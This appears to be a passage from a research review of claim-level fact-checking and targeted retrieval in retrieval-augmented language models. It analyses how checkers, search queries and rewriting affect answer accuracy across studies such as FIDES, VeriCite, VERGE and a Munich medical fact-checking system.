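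How much a query helps must also depend on what the model learned in training. The same kind of query raised Llama 2 7B's biography score by 41.5 points and GPT-4o's by 2.1. Even a perfect query adds little if the model could have answered correctly without retrieval, as Llama 3 70B could for most of the exam questions.

The biography test also favours this kind of search because FActScore checks claims against Wikipedia, the same source the system copies from. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) rechecked biography claims against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of the web, and the share of supported claims fell by about twenty points for methods that write long answers. Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the claims that the web supported. A system that searched more widely could therefore find true facts and lose points for including them.

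To test the hypothesis directly, researchers could ask for the same fact in two ways, once naming the drug or disease and once only describing it, while keeping the model and document collection the same. If the hypothesis is right, searching with claims from a draft should help mainly when the question doesn't name the drug or disease. None of the studies discussed here ran this comparison.

### Queries written before or after an answer

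*FaVe* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) provides a rougher test. Its system breaks a question into sub-questions before it writes any answer. It samples eight sets of sub-questions and picks one using the model's judgement of relevance and the search engine's score for the best document. It then answers each sub-question separately from two documents and joins the answers. The main experiments used Vicuna-13B, a small open model from 2023.

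They compared this with ordinary retrieval and with a chain of queries, where the model answers one sub-question before writing the next. *Claim recall* is the share of claims in a reference answer that the system's answer covers. *Citation recall* is the share of the system's own claims that its cited documents support. ELI5 contains questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and StrategyQA contains yes/no questions that require several facts. All figures are percentages.

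| Method | ELI5 claim recall | ELI5 citation recall | StrategyQA claim recall | StrategyQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search with the question | 10.4 | 45.4 | 8.1 | 51.8 |
| Chain of queries | 11.3 | 45.8 | 13.5 | 57.5 |
| FaVe | 15.3 | 55.8 | 18.3 | 60.4 |

One StrategyQA question asks whether someone in Mumbai would call *Solanum melongena* an eggplant. To answer it, a system has to find that the plant's name in South Asia is brinjal, a word the question doesn't contain. Using such questions as search queries gave accuracy barely above chance. The chain of queries improved claim recall by 5.4 points on StrategyQA but by only 0.9 on ELI5, whose questions depend less on intermediate facts. This is what the hypothesis predicts, although the chain also collected more documents.

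FaVe doesn't isolate the effect of searching by claim, because it writes its queries before there are any claims to check. It also uses more documents than ordinary retrieval and answers each part separately. On ELI5, it uses the sub-questions only to reorder 100 candidates that a keyword search with the user's original question already found.

The comparison with the chain is more informative because an earlier answer in the chain can influence the next search. In one example, a user asks how devices measure their remaining battery. The search returns a passage about a nanowire battery, the model wrongly answers that nanowires measure battery life, and its next query is "How does the nanowire work?" When Kim, Lee and colleagues let FaVe's later sub-questions depend on earlier answers in this way, coverage on ELI5 fell to about the level of ordinary retrieval.

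On StrategyQA, the chain did better than independent sub-questions when its first step found a correct fact, which happened less than 18 per cent of the time, and worse when it didn't. Searching with a model's own answer thus seems to help if that answer is right, and current models would be right far more often than Vicuna-13B.

### Searching with each fact in a draft

*Decomposing and Revising What Language Models Generate* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing search by individual claim. Its system, FIDES, drafts a long answer without retrieval, replaces pronouns with names, and splits each sentence into single facts. It then searches Bing for each fact, keeps the best four-sentence extract, and edits the answer if the extract contradicts the fact.

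In one experiment, they replaced the facts with generated questions, the kind of query that RARR uses, and kept the step that combines evidence for each sentence. They scored the results with an F1 that combines how well the evidence supports each sentence and how much of the evidence is useful. With GPT-3.5, generated questions lowered this score by 7 to 20 points on all five tests. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, it fell from 71.4 to 60.2.

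This experiment isolates the effect of query wording better than any other here, but it measures whether the retrieved text supports a claim, not whether the claim is true. If a false claim leads to a page that repeats the mistake, as with the Californian peaches, the search still counts as a success. The FIDES result therefore shows that facts are good queries for finding agreement with a draft, but questions may still work better for a system that needs to correct the draft.

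The edits themselves had little effect, changing the average support for GPT-3.5's sentences by at most 1.6 points on any test and slightly lowering it on one. Yan, Chen and colleagues report "abnormal editing" in 44 per cent of cases with GPT-3.5 and 20 per cent with Llama 3 70B, apparently meaning set-ups in which editing lowered a score. They did not compare FIDES with a search that uses the question alone. The nearest baseline searches with the question and the whole draft, so the study can't show whether FIDES finds better evidence than ordinary question-driven retrieval.

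### Checking without a second search

*VeriCite* (Qian, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested the opposite combination, a system that checks claims but never searches for them. The system retrieves five passages using the question and drafts an answer with citations. TRUE, a model trained to judge whether one text follows from another, checks each statement against the passages it cites, and the system drops the statements that fail. The system also extracts evidence from each passage separately, checks it the same way, and merges everything that passed into a final answer.

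On ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions with several valid answers, Llama 3 8B covered 41.63 per cent of the reference answers with the check and 41.59 per cent without it. Its citation quality (F1) was 77.73 with the check and 68.91 without it. The check made the answers easier to verify but no more correct. A checker that only deletes statements cannot supply a missing fact, which is the main argument for searching again after a failed check. VeriCite never searches again, so its results can't show how much a second search would add.

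The citation gain may also be somewhat inflated. The benchmark behind these scores normally uses TRUE to grade citations. If it did so here, the checker would have removed exactly the statements that the grader would have marked down.

On ELI5, answers from VeriCite covered fewer of the reference claims than answers from ordinary retrieval, by 1.4 to 2.2 points across all five models tested. Deleting unsupported statements may have removed correct ones, as it did when Li and Flanigan tried it, but Qian and colleagues tested the effect of the check only on ASQA.

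### Long research reports

In 2026 researchers turned to testing reports by "deep research" agents, which search the web repeatedly and then write a long text with citations. Most of the new tests measure the accuracy of the finished report, and none appears to compare repairs made by searching for the question with repairs made by searching for the claim.

Their checking rules do reflect the problems described above. *DREAM* (2026) checks the 30 most important claims in a report and leaves the claimed values out of its search queries. To check a claim that inflation dropped to 2 per cent, for example, it searches for the current inflation rate, then looks separately for supporting and contradicting evidence. *DeepResearchEval* (2026) labels statements Right, Wrong or Unknown, much as RAC does, but counts a statement as Wrong if it mixes accurate and inaccurate details. For *DeepFact* (2026),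 experts wrote questions in their own fields and chose reports they felt able to verify, including some from OpenAI's and Google's research agents. *DeepFact* tests how well a system finds errors, not whether it can correct them.

There is less evidence on correction. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) found deep research agents unreliable when they had to revise a report over several turns, so a good search may not be enough if the agent can't make the change cleanly. In *FactCorrector*, Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues (2026) compared their own correction system with RAC on long answers. RAC had a slightly higher share of supported claims in one set of results with the open model GPT-OSS, but *FactCorrector* made larger gains overall. Some corrected answers contained many more claims than the originals, which makes before-and-after scores harder to compare. Both systems left answers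 unchanged when they were already true. Because the study compared two complete systems, it doesn't show what either gained from its search method.

*CompareDR* (2026) includes a control that would be useful in such experiments. After grading a report, a model reviews each score using newly found evidence, and may change the score only if it names the fact that the evidence altered. In the control condition, the model reviews the same scores without new evidence, which separates the effect of the documents from the effect of reviewing the scores again. The LEAF study has no equivalent control.

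## Experiments on checking, searching and rewriting taken singly

The comparisons in the last two sections are mostly between whole systems, so a gain could come from almost any part of a system. Other experiments test the check, the search or the revision separately. The clearest result is that a checker can find most of the unsupported claims in a set of answers even though most of the claims it flags are actually supported.

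### How many flags are right

Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, measured this on RAGTruth, a collection of answers, summaries and descriptions that language models wrote from a supplied source. Human annotators had marked the unsupported words in each text. A version of Llama 2 trained to recognise faulty texts flagged 916 of the 2,700 in the test set. A simple program split these into 7,926 claims, and Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from 2024, judged whether the source supported each claim. The score for a claim compares the probabilities that the model gives to two possible replies:

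P(support) = P("Yes") / ( P("Yes") + P("No") )

A claim failed if its score was below 0.5.

Mulakkayala and colleagues could match 6,921 of the claims to the annotators' markings, and 1,206 of those contained unsupported words. The checker flagged 1,035 of these 1,206 (85.8 per cent). It also flagged 1,549 claims that the annotators had left unmarked, so 40.1 per cent of its flags agreed with the annotators.

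That second figure depends heavily on how common unsupported claims are. The checker wrongly flagged 27 per cent of the supported claims, which outnumbered the unsupported ones by almost five to one. With the same error rates, 76 per cent of its flags would be right if half of the claims were unsupported, but only 14 per cent if one claim in 20 were. As in the earlier MedQA calculation, a more accurate answering model makes the flags less reliable.

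Changing the threshold doesn't solve the problem:

| A claim fails below | Claims flagged | Flags that were right | Unsupported claims found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2,050 | 46.4% | 78.9% |
| 0.5 | 2,584 | 40.1% | 85.8% |
| 0.9 | 3,315 | 33.1% | 91.0% |

In Fact-Check-then-RAG, each failed claim adds its documents to the new prompt. With a checker like this one, most of those documents would concern claims that needed no correction. The true figures may be somewhat better, because annotators can overlook errors and the program's claims didn't line up exactly with the marked words. But this checker received the source without having to search for it, so its task was easier than that of RAFE, the LEAF checker.

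The trained Llama 2 model flagged 916 texts, of which annotators had judged 176 clean. The claim check led to edits in 83.5 per cent of those 176, but the model had already passed 1,581 other clean texts, so the system edited only about 8 per cent of all clean texts in the test set. A quick check of the whole answer before splitting it into claims therefore seems a good way to limit false alarms, and Fact-Check-then-RAG has no such stage. However, the model also passed 203 of the 943 faulty texts, which never reached the claim check. The model came from the best of five training runs, one of which failed completely, so a typical run might do worse.

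A threshold that suits one task may not suit another. About half of the claims in answers to questions fell below 0.5, compared with a third of those in summaries.

### True claims that fail the check

RAGTruth supplies the source, so a claim can't fail there because of a bad search. In *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024) searched Wikipedia for evidence on each factual step, so a bad search could leave a claim unsupported. They used 1,002 step-by-step answers from three models that are now old. Annotators read up to three paragraphs per step and found full support for 44 per cent of the steps and no support for 39 per cent.

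To find out why, Jacovi and colleagues examined 40 unsupported steps, ten from each of their four sets of questions. Nineteen were wrong and 21 were true. In 13 of the true steps, the paragraphs were relevant but left out something a reader needed to know, such as which football teams play in Spain's La Liga. In six others, the search had returned irrelevant paragraphs. Of the remaining two, one made two claims, only one of which the evidence supported, and the other mentioned "Brown" without making clear that it meant the basketball player Jaylen Brown.

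With only 40 cases, the real share of wrong steps could be anywhere from about a third to nearly two thirds. Repeating the search with the same claim would probably not have helped with the 13 steps that lacked background knowledge, because each needed a separate query for the missing fact. RAFE could in principle write that query as its second or third. When the annotators found support, it was usually in the first paragraph they read, so reading further down the results seldom helped.

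The evidence source also affects how many claims fail. *MedRAGChecker* compares two databases of linked medical facts, used with the same checking models. With no database, the measured hallucination rate was 29.2 per cent. Adding the database with 94 per cent coverage lowered it to 25.2 per cent, but adding the one with 63 per cent coverage raised it to 34.2 per cent. For answers from the medical model Meditron3-8B, adding the sparser database raised the measured rate from 14.6 to 27.3 per cent.

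A checker that searches PubMed abstracts can mark a true claim as unsupported when the evidence appears only in the full article. *Med-V1* (2026) describes a biomedical checker that reads only titles and abstracts. Two annotators reviewed 100 of its verdicts on claims from clinical guidelines, and they needed a separate category for claims whose support might be in the full article but not in the abstract.

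The experiments by Jacovi and colleagues also support checking answers piece by piece. When GPT-3 judged whole answers, its F1, averaged over correct and incorrect answers, was 35.6. This rose to 71.9 when it judged each step and marked any answer with a faulty step as incorrect. But 18.5 per cent of the answers contained a step that did not follow from the ones before it, and the prompted models tended to call such steps correct. They could therefore pass a medical answer whose facts are all true but whose conclusion doesn't follow. Newer models should be better at both tasks, though the experiments can't show by how much.

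### Genuine evidence about the wrong thing

A claim can also pass because the checker matched it with real evidence on another subject. *VERGE* (Hooman, Nigam and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in a system that reads doctors' notes. For each note, Llama 3.1 8B records whether the patient has any of six possible warning signs of bowel cancer or a family history of the disease, and quotes the words that support each "yes". The system first checks that the quotation is in the note, then uses another prompt to check whether it supports the finding.

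In one case, the model recorded abdominal pain and quoted as evidence a sentence about bright red blood after a bowel movement. The sentence was in the note, but it described rectal bleeding. A checker that only confirmed that the quotation appeared in the note would have accepted the finding of abdominal pain.

This type of error was much more common than invented quotations. Of the 367 answers that failed the check, 222 failed because the evidence did not support the finding in context, and at most 67 because the quotation was missing or matched the note poorly. Many of the others were "no" answers where the note did contain evidence of the finding. The counts come from one small model's errors, as judged by the system's own checker, so they are weak evidence of how often a stronger model would make the same mistake.

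*Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns of a similar error in retrieved passages, where a wrong name can seem supported because the passage shares keywords with the answer. It proposes comparing each name in the answer with the evidence separately. For a medical claim, that would mean confirming that the passage is about the same drug and disease before considering what it says about them.

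Several medical papers may report on the same trial. According to *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026), medical checkers based on language models give this repeated evidence too much weight. RAFE collects up to nine passages for each statement, so it could count one trial several times.

A checker can also reject a correct answer because it misapplies evidence. *VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026) describes a checker for figures from company reports that rejected a correct answer about the 2025 financial year after comparing it with figures for 2026. In a targeted-retrieval system, this kind of error would send the correct answer back for regeneration, possibly along with documents about the wrong year.

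### Specific claims as search queries

Once a claim fails its check, the system has to search with it or with a query based on it. In *How Grounded is Wikipedia?*, Walden, Ricci and colleagues (2025) tested how well searches with different kinds of claims find the evidence for them, using articles about 1,485 people. GPT-4o-mini had marked up to three sentences of evidence for each claim. One of the retrievers was ColBERTv2, a version of the retriever that RAFE uses. The table gives its scores from 0 to 100, which are higher when relevant sentences appear near the top of the first five results.

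| Query | Text searched | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A claim from the body of an article | One source cited for it | 70.0 |
| A claim from the article's introduction | The body of the article | 52.6 |
| A request for the person's life story | All the cited sources | 24.5 |

Walden and colleagues suggest that detailed claims do best because they share more words and meaning with their evidence. This seems likely, but the searched text also changes from row to row. A single source contains much less text to search than all the sources together, and the life-story request has far more relevant sentences to find.

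Their other comparison keeps the task the same and varies the number of sentences in the evidence. For claims from introductions, one of the scores fell from 88 with one sentence of evidence to 57 with two and 34 with three. The column headings in this part of the paper seem to be in the wrong order, since they imply that ten results contain less of the evidence than five do. Whatever the correct order, every score in the comparison fell by at least 12 points with each added sentence.

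The sentences that support a claim are often far apart. When a claim had more than one sentence of evidence, those sentences were on average 8.7 sentences apart for body claims and 14.6 for introduction claims. Searching longer passages would bring more of them together but would make it harder to see which words support the claim. A reranker trained to reason about relevance helped more, raising the scores of a simple keyword search from 50 to 61 for introduction claims and from 62 to 73 for body claims.

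A statement about the best treatment for a particular patient usually needs evidence about the diagnosis, the treatment and perhaps the patient's age. Judging by these results, the whole statement would make a poor query, and a system might do better to search for each piece of evidence separately.

The queries in this study also differ from those in a targeted-retrieval system. They are claims from Wikipedia, most of them presumably true, and the test includes only claims with known evidence. Claims that have failed a check tend to be false or to have evidence that is hard to find, and either problem should make retrieval harder than it was here.

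### When the claim is false

A passage that supports a true claim tends to contain all of the claim's key terms, but a passage that corrects a false claim may not. Suppose a draft states that protamine reverses the blood thinner warfarin. Protamine actually reverses heparin, another blood thinner, and vitamin K reverses warfarin. The passage that would correct the draft may mention warfarin and vitamin K but never protamine, so a passage about heparin and protamine can match the query just as well. The wrong term makes the search favour text that resembles the mistake, as happened with RAFE's query about microtubules.

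A search with a critical question may avoid this. *AVERITEC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) contains 4,568 claims that professional fact-checkers had investigated, most of which the evidence refutes. Schlichtkrull and colleagues' system searched Google with the main words of each claim and then with questions generated by BLOOM, a small open model from 2022. The prompt for these questions presents the claim as outrageous and asks what its critics would want to know. In preliminary experiments, Schlichtkrull and colleagues found this hostile tone crucial for finding useful results that the claim itself had not returned, but they give no figures.

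One claim in the collection is that petrol should not cost less in Nigeria than in Saudi Arabia. The matching questions are about the price in each country in October 2020. They leave out the disputed comparison, so a page that repeats it has no advantage in the search.

The questions need to be good, however. In a manual review of 20 claims, searching with the claim and BLOOM's questions found useful evidence for nine. Questions written by people would have found the right evidence for 16, but those people had an advantage because they had read the fact-checkers' articles and knew where the weak points were. A model correcting its own draft has no such article, though a current model should write much better questions than BLOOM did.

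In the same work, BLOOM also wrote a question that each retrieved sentence would answer, to help rank the results. When its prompt included the original claim, it wrote questions about the claim that were unrelated to the retrieved sentence.

A direct test of the risk would search for the same evidence twice, once with a true claim and once with a false version of it. FEVER, the set of claims about Wikipedia facts, would suit this test because its false claims are altered versions of existing sentences. Schlichtkrull and colleagues consider this a defect in a fact-checking dataset, since real falsehoods don't arise that way, but here it would keep everything except the error constant. Yoon and colleagues also used FEVER, but they compared different claims, so their experiment doesn't settle the question.

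### Claims added to the question

A more cautious design keeps the question as the main query and uses claims as extra ones. Ding, Rodríguez Méndez and Omran (2026), in *Reading Between the Citations*, tried this on 127 papers about computer analysis of 3D scans. They extracted 8,260 claims that these papers make about one another, for example that a method is too slow for large scenes. For each question, the system searched with the question and with up to five related claims, then put the ten best passages, but not the claims, in the answering model's prompt.

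GPT-4o compared the answers with those of a system that searched with the question alone. Over three runs of 15 questions, it preferred the version with claims 24 times and the question-only version 14 times, with seven ties. This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.14), especially since the 45 comparisons repeat the same 15 questions.

The way the system merges its results may explain why the effect was so small. Under the usual formula for this kind of merging, a passage receives points from every list it appears in:

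points = w / (60 + rank)

The weight w is 2.0 for the question's list and 0.4 for a claim's list. A passage that ranks first for one claim but is missing from the question's list scores 0.4/61, or about 0.007, while the last of the question's 15 results scores 2.0/75, or about 0.027. The model reads only ten passages, so a passage found by just one claim can never reach it. Claims can reorder the question's results, but they can add new ones only when several claims retrieve the same passage or when an extra search within the papers they connect brings in more.

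Ding and colleagues chose these weights to keep claims from displacing the question. That is sensible when many claims are only loosely related to the question, but the result can't show the effect of using a claim as the query instead of the question. They also took their claims from published papers, not from a draft answer that had failed a check.

Before settling on this design, they tried adding the claims to the prompt, which made no measurable difference to the answers. Restricting the search to papers named in the claims didn't change the retrieved passages, because the question already led to those papers.

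*Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) also reports no benefit from extra queries, as answers scored 0.897 for faithfulness with either one search or several. But this measure counts only contradictions with the supplied passages, and a model given no passages scored 0.978 because it had nothing to contradict. A test of search queries needs to measure whether they retrieve the right evidence, which this score doesn't do.

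### Deleting, replacing or rewriting a failed claim

Mulakkayala and colleagues also compared three ways of repairing the 916 flagged texts. The first deletes every claim that fails the check. The second replaces the claim with the most similar wording in the source, and deletes the claim if the replacement also fails. The third uses a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to rewrite the claim, and falls back on replacement and then deletion if the rewrite fails. Before accepting any new wording, the system looks for numbers, dates and names that are not in the source and runs the check again.

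In one example, the source says a woman could be sentenced to 15 years in prison, and the claim adds that police arrested her on 26 March, an unsupported date. Deletion removes the whole claim, while the other two methods keep the 15 years and drop the date.

Three models then judged whether each text contained anything unsupported. The last three columns show by how many percentage points each repair lowered the share of texts judged faulty. The 74.8 per cent is calculated from the paper's separate figures for clean and faulty texts.

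| Repair | Text kept | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 64.3% | 39.2 | 26.1 | 4.3 |
| Replace | 74.8% | 31.7 | 22.3 | 2.8 |
| Rewrite | 80.1% | 28.4 | 20.9 | 1.5 |

All three judges ranked the methods in the same order, with deletion removing the most unsupported content and rewriting the least. The sizes of the effects are much less certain, because the judges flagged 74 to 98 per cent of the texts that the annotators considered clean. The Qwen judge is also the same model as the checker, so it may make the same mistakes. The Llama judge still flagged 65 per cent of the texts after every claim that the checker had flagged was deleted.

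The measure also favours deletion, since a shorter text has fewer places for an error. Nobody assessed whether the repaired texts were still useful. In a restaurant description, the second method replaced a claim about the atmosphere with a sentence about a confusing menu. This replacement counts as preserved text, although the original meaning is lost.

The third method also rewrites less than its name suggests. Of the 3,014 claims that failed the check, the system accepted a rewrite for 913, replaced 459 with source wording and deleted the other 1,642. The experiment therefore compares deleting all the failed claims with deleting just over half of them.

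The choice between deletion and rewriting matters more when the checker raises many false alarms. In the 176 texts flagged by mistake, deletion removed a quarter of the text and rewriting removed a tenth. If most flags are wrong, rewriting does less damage, even if it leaves more errors.

None of the three methods retrieves new documents, so the results are little evidence of what regenerating an answer with new documents would do. It might restore lost content or introduce new errors.

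### How a second reading changes the answer

Hooman and colleagues tested revision over several rounds. When one of the system's answers about a note failed the check, the model reread the same note with a list of the problems and gave a new "yes" or "no", for up to five rounds. Of 4,033 answers, 367 entered this loop:

| Outcome | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Settled on the same label | 226 | 61.6% |
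| Settled after a change of label | 80 | 21.8% |
| Still unresolved after five rounds | 59 | 16.1% |
| Technical error | 2 | 0.5% |

So most of the flagged answers didn't change. Presumably some had been flagged by mistake and others were errors that the model repeated, but the published results don't separate the two.

The final labels of the unresolved answers can depend on the arbitrary limit of five rounds. An answer leaves the loop as soon as its label stays the same, so the label of an answer still unresolved after five rounds must have changed every time. Five changes turn a "yes" into a "no". The published counts fit this explanation, since 133 labels ended up different from the original but only 80 answers settled after a change. With a limit of four rounds, most of the unresolved answers would have ended on their original label. The system sends these cases to a person for review,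 but its accuracy figures include the labels they had after the fifth round.

According to one clinician's reading of the notes, 98 of the changed labels became right and 35 became wrong. Most of the gain came from removing false "yes" answers. The share of "yes" labels that were right rose from 76.4 to 84.9 per cent, while the share of real findings detected barely changed, from 70.5 to 70.2 per cent.

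In a review of missed findings, Hooman and colleagues saw cases where the checker correctly rejected a quotation, but the system then answered "no" without searching the rest of the note for better evidence. Searching again after a failed check should help, but VERGE retrieves medical literature only before its first answer, so its results can't confirm this.

They also tried using the model's uncertainty to choose which "no" answers to review, a trigger similar to FLARE's. Of 571 uncertain answers, only 53 were wrong. The review corrected five of them and turned 35 correct answers into errors.

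### Telling the model what was wrong

New documents help only if the model uses them. *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG* (2026) divides the reasoning behind medical questions into parts and traces how models handled the evidence for each. In 28.4 per cent of these parts, models relied on what they had learned in training instead of the retrieved evidence. The evidence itself was at fault in 7.0 per cent. This may help explain why Llama 3 kept so many wrong answers after regeneration in the LEAF experiments.

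A model might be less likely to ignore evidence if it is told specifically what is wrong with its answer. Hall and colleagues tested this on calculations from company reports. Their checker takes the required figures from the data tags that companies attach to their official filings, and the formula from a source other than the model's answer. A program called a solver then tests whether the answer agrees with both. If it doesn't, the solver can identify which figures and formula conflict with the answer, and whether the answer is too high or too low.

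In the generic version of the repair test, the model received its old answer, the evidence and a request to revise the calculation. In the specific version, it also received the solver's account of the error. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers that each model corrected on a set of questions built from US filings.

| Model | Generic retry | Specific feedback, first attempt | Specific feedback, up to three attempts |
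|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23.1 | 40.5 | 55.6 |
| Fin-o1-8B | 26.1 | 57.0 | 69.9 |
| Qwen3-30B | 6.5 | 46.3 | 47.7 |

On a second dataset, FinanceBench, generic retries corrected nothing. Specific feedback corrected 20, 9 and 50 per cent within three attempts, listing the models in the same order.

The differences are large, but Hall and colleagues warn against treating them as a controlled comparison because the generic and specific versions covered different groups of wrong answers. The feedback can also nearly give the answer away, since a model that receives the right figures and formula only has to do the arithmetic. A medical checker can seldom be so precise. It might report that a drug doesn't work the way the draft claims, but it has no solver to derive the correct mechanism.

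The test also left out correct answers that the checker had rejected. The checker rejected 294 of Qwen3-30B's answers to the questions from US filings, and 63 of those were right. Specific feedback on those 63 would be an instruction to replace a correct figure with a wrong one. The Fact-Check-then-RAG prompt avoids this danger by leaving out the verdict. To find out whether leaving it out is worth the lost information, an experiment would have to use both kinds of prompt on the same rejected answers, including the correct ones, and count how many became right and how many became wrong.

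## What medical experts found when they read the answers

Exam scores can't show whether an answer contains a wrong dose or omits a warning, so someone with medical training has to read the text. Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* to test a system from the Technical University of Munich, comparing answers to 215 questions before and after correction.

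### A search for the question, then one for each claim

The Munich system retrieves documents based on the question and also runs a separate search for each claim. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, does all the writing and checking. The main document collection consists of guidelines on prostate and breast cancer.

1. The system retrieves seven passages with the question, and the model answers from them.
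2. The model splits the answer into claims, typically about seven.
3. For each claim, the system retrieves seven new passages, and the model labels the claim TRUE or FALSE.
4. The model rewrites the FALSE claims and checks them again, for up to three rounds.
5. It rebuilds the answer with the rewritten claims.

The checker can also consult the question, so a statement about the patient's age doesn't fail just because no guideline mentions that patient.

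The Munich drafts, unlike those in Fact-Check-then-RAG, already draw on retrieved passages, so the only errors left to correct are those that remain after question-driven retrieval. The results therefore show what checking and correcting claims adds to that retrieval, but not whether it could replace it.

### Better and worse answers

The questions came from four sets. A radiation oncology expert wrote the first two from the guidelines that the system searches. The third consists of 40 anonymised cases from a tumor board, a meeting where specialists from several fields decide on a patient's treatment. The fourth is an existing set of neurology questions.

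| Set | Questions | Answers improved | Answers made worse | No claim flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation (prostate cancer) | 50 | 20% | 8% | 56% |
| Test (prostate and breast cancer) | 60 | 10% | 0% | 88.3% |
| Tumor board | 40 | 50% | 7.5% | 20% |
| Neurology | 65 | 7.7% | 3% | 81.8% |

Correction improved about 41 of the 215 answers, made nine worse, and changed the rest without making them better or worse overall. The tumor board cases account for 20 of the improvements, although they make up less than a fifth of the questions.

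Vladika and colleagues explain the difference by how closely the questions match the guidelines. When a question was written from a guideline passage, the first search usually finds that passage, so there is little to correct. No guideline contains a ready answer to a tumor board case. This explanation is plausible, and it suggests that the three easier sets understate how useful a check would be in a hospital. But the tumor board result rests on only 40 cases, and its ratings are among the least reliable in the study.

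The headline figure also changed before publication. The preprint, *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering through Atomic Fact Checking* (Vladika, Domres and colleagues, 2025), reported that correction improved 40 per cent of the tumor board answers and made 6 per cent worse. Those percentages correspond to 20 and three answers out of 50, and the published ones to 20 and three out of 40. The preprint's figures for the test and neurology sets also fit a total of 50, so the published article seems to have corrected the totals without changing the ratings. Corrected totals can't explain why the precision of the tumor board flags fell from 97 per cent in the preprint to 85 per cent in the published article.

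### Who rated the answers

Four blinded raters independently assessed the test set, and the majority rating was used. A fifth blinded rater settled ties. One medically trained scientist, a joint first author of the study, rated the validation and tumor board sets under the supervision of the expert who had written the prompts. Vladika and colleagues don't describe those ratings as blinded. They also don't state who rated the neurology answers or what they withheld from the blinded raters. The largest improvement is therefore based on the ratings of one person, who may have known which answer was the corrected one.

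Agreement among the four test-set raters looks high by one measure and low by another. All four agreed in 85 per cent of cases, but Fleiss' kappa was only 0.16. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Vladika and colleagues call the low value an artefact, because nearly all the checker's verdicts were right. If raters approve 95 per cent of verdicts, two of them will agree about 90 per cent of the time by chance, which leaves little room for agreement above chance.

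That is true, but the low kappa also matters for the few verdicts that a rater objected to. The reported figures imply that when one rater called a verdict wrong, each of the others agreed only about one time in five. Majority voting discards an objection that only one rater raised. Some of those objections were presumably mistakes, but others may have identified real errors that the other three raters missed, so the 100 per cent precision on this set may be too high.

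### How many errors the checker found

In the next table, sensitivity is the share of false claims that the checker flagged, and precision is the share of its flags that were right. The last two columns cover two of the error types that the raters distinguished.

| Set | Sensitivity | Precision | Hallucinations found | Inaccuracies found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 78% | 66% | 50% | 58% |
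| Test | 47% | 100% | 38% | 50% |
| Tumor board | 46% | 85% | 25% | 27% |
| Neurology | 52% | 86% | 0% | 50% |

The sensitivity figure from the validation questions is probably too high, because Vladika and colleagues refined their prompts on those questions. Adding four worked examples to the prompts raised sensitivity there from 44 to 78 per cent and lowered precision from 95 to 61 per cent. On the three sets they didn't use for tuning, the checker missed about half of the false claims.

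The hallucination detection rate of up to 80 per cent mentioned in the abstract is not in this table. It matches a separate test in which MedGemma 27B replaced GPT-4o on the validation questions. The highest rate for the main system is 50 per cent.

These detection rates are all imprecise because hallucinations were rare. They made up 1 or 2 per cent of claims in three sets and rounded to zero in the neurology set. Each set had between 404 and 519 claims, so the whole study contained about 20 hallucinations at most. The 38 per cent on the test set is probably three out of eight, and the 25 per cent for the tumor board is probably one out of four. One more detection would have raised the tumor board figure to 50 per cent.

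When the checker flagged a real error, rewriting improved the claim in 92 to 100 per cent of cases. Missed errors therefore limited this system more than failed repairs did, unlike in most of the LEAF exam tests. Correcting a short claim using relevant passages may be easier than choosing a new answer to an exam question.

### Whether each claim needs its own search

Vladika and colleagues tested targeted retrieval in one of the Munich experiments. The system checked and rewrote claims using either the passages already retrieved for the question or new passages retrieved for each claim. The new passages improved both precision and sensitivity, though the main article doesn't give the size of either gain.

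This tests using the claim as a query more directly than the LEAF comparison does, because both versions check drafts from the same model with the same kind of prompt. The result also makes sense, since the model had already used the first seven passages to write its draft. If those passages lack the fact needed to correct a claim, rereading them won't help.

But the number of passages also differs. With seven claims, the new searches can return up to 49, compared with seven for the question. A fairer control would use the question to retrieve as many passages as the claim searches do. The experiment also measured how well the system checked claims, and better checking doesn't guarantee a better final answer.

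Other changes to the checker helped less. Basing each verdict on several predictions raised F1 slightly but lowered sensitivity, so Vladika and colleagues left it out. Repeating the correction loop cut false alarms from 2 per cent of claims after the first round to about zero after the third.

### What happens with other models

Vladika and colleagues also ran the system with six open models on the 50 validation questions, again with human ratings. Each model wrote, checked and corrected its own answers. All figures are percentages.

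| Model | Errors found | Flags that were right | False alarms that became errors | Answers improved | Answers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78 | 66 | 0 | 20 | 8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 46 | 68 | 30 | 20 | 4 |
| MedGemma 27B | 83 | 79 | 44 | 30 | 6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 61 | 83 | 50 | 8 | 6 |
| OpenBioLLM 70B | 33 | 88 | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 56 | 80 | 0 | 18 | 16 |
| Qwen 3 Medical 32B | 55 | 72 | 14 | 24 | 10 |

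The fourth column gives the share of correct claims that the model flagged by mistake and then rewrote into false ones. These shares depend on only a handful of claims per model, but they show that false alarms can introduce errors. With Qwen 3 32B, correction improved nine answers and made eight worse. With OpenBioLLM, a medical version of Llama 3, it improved two and made five worse. Medical training didn't reliably help, since MedGemma did better than the general model it came from and OpenBioLLM did worse.

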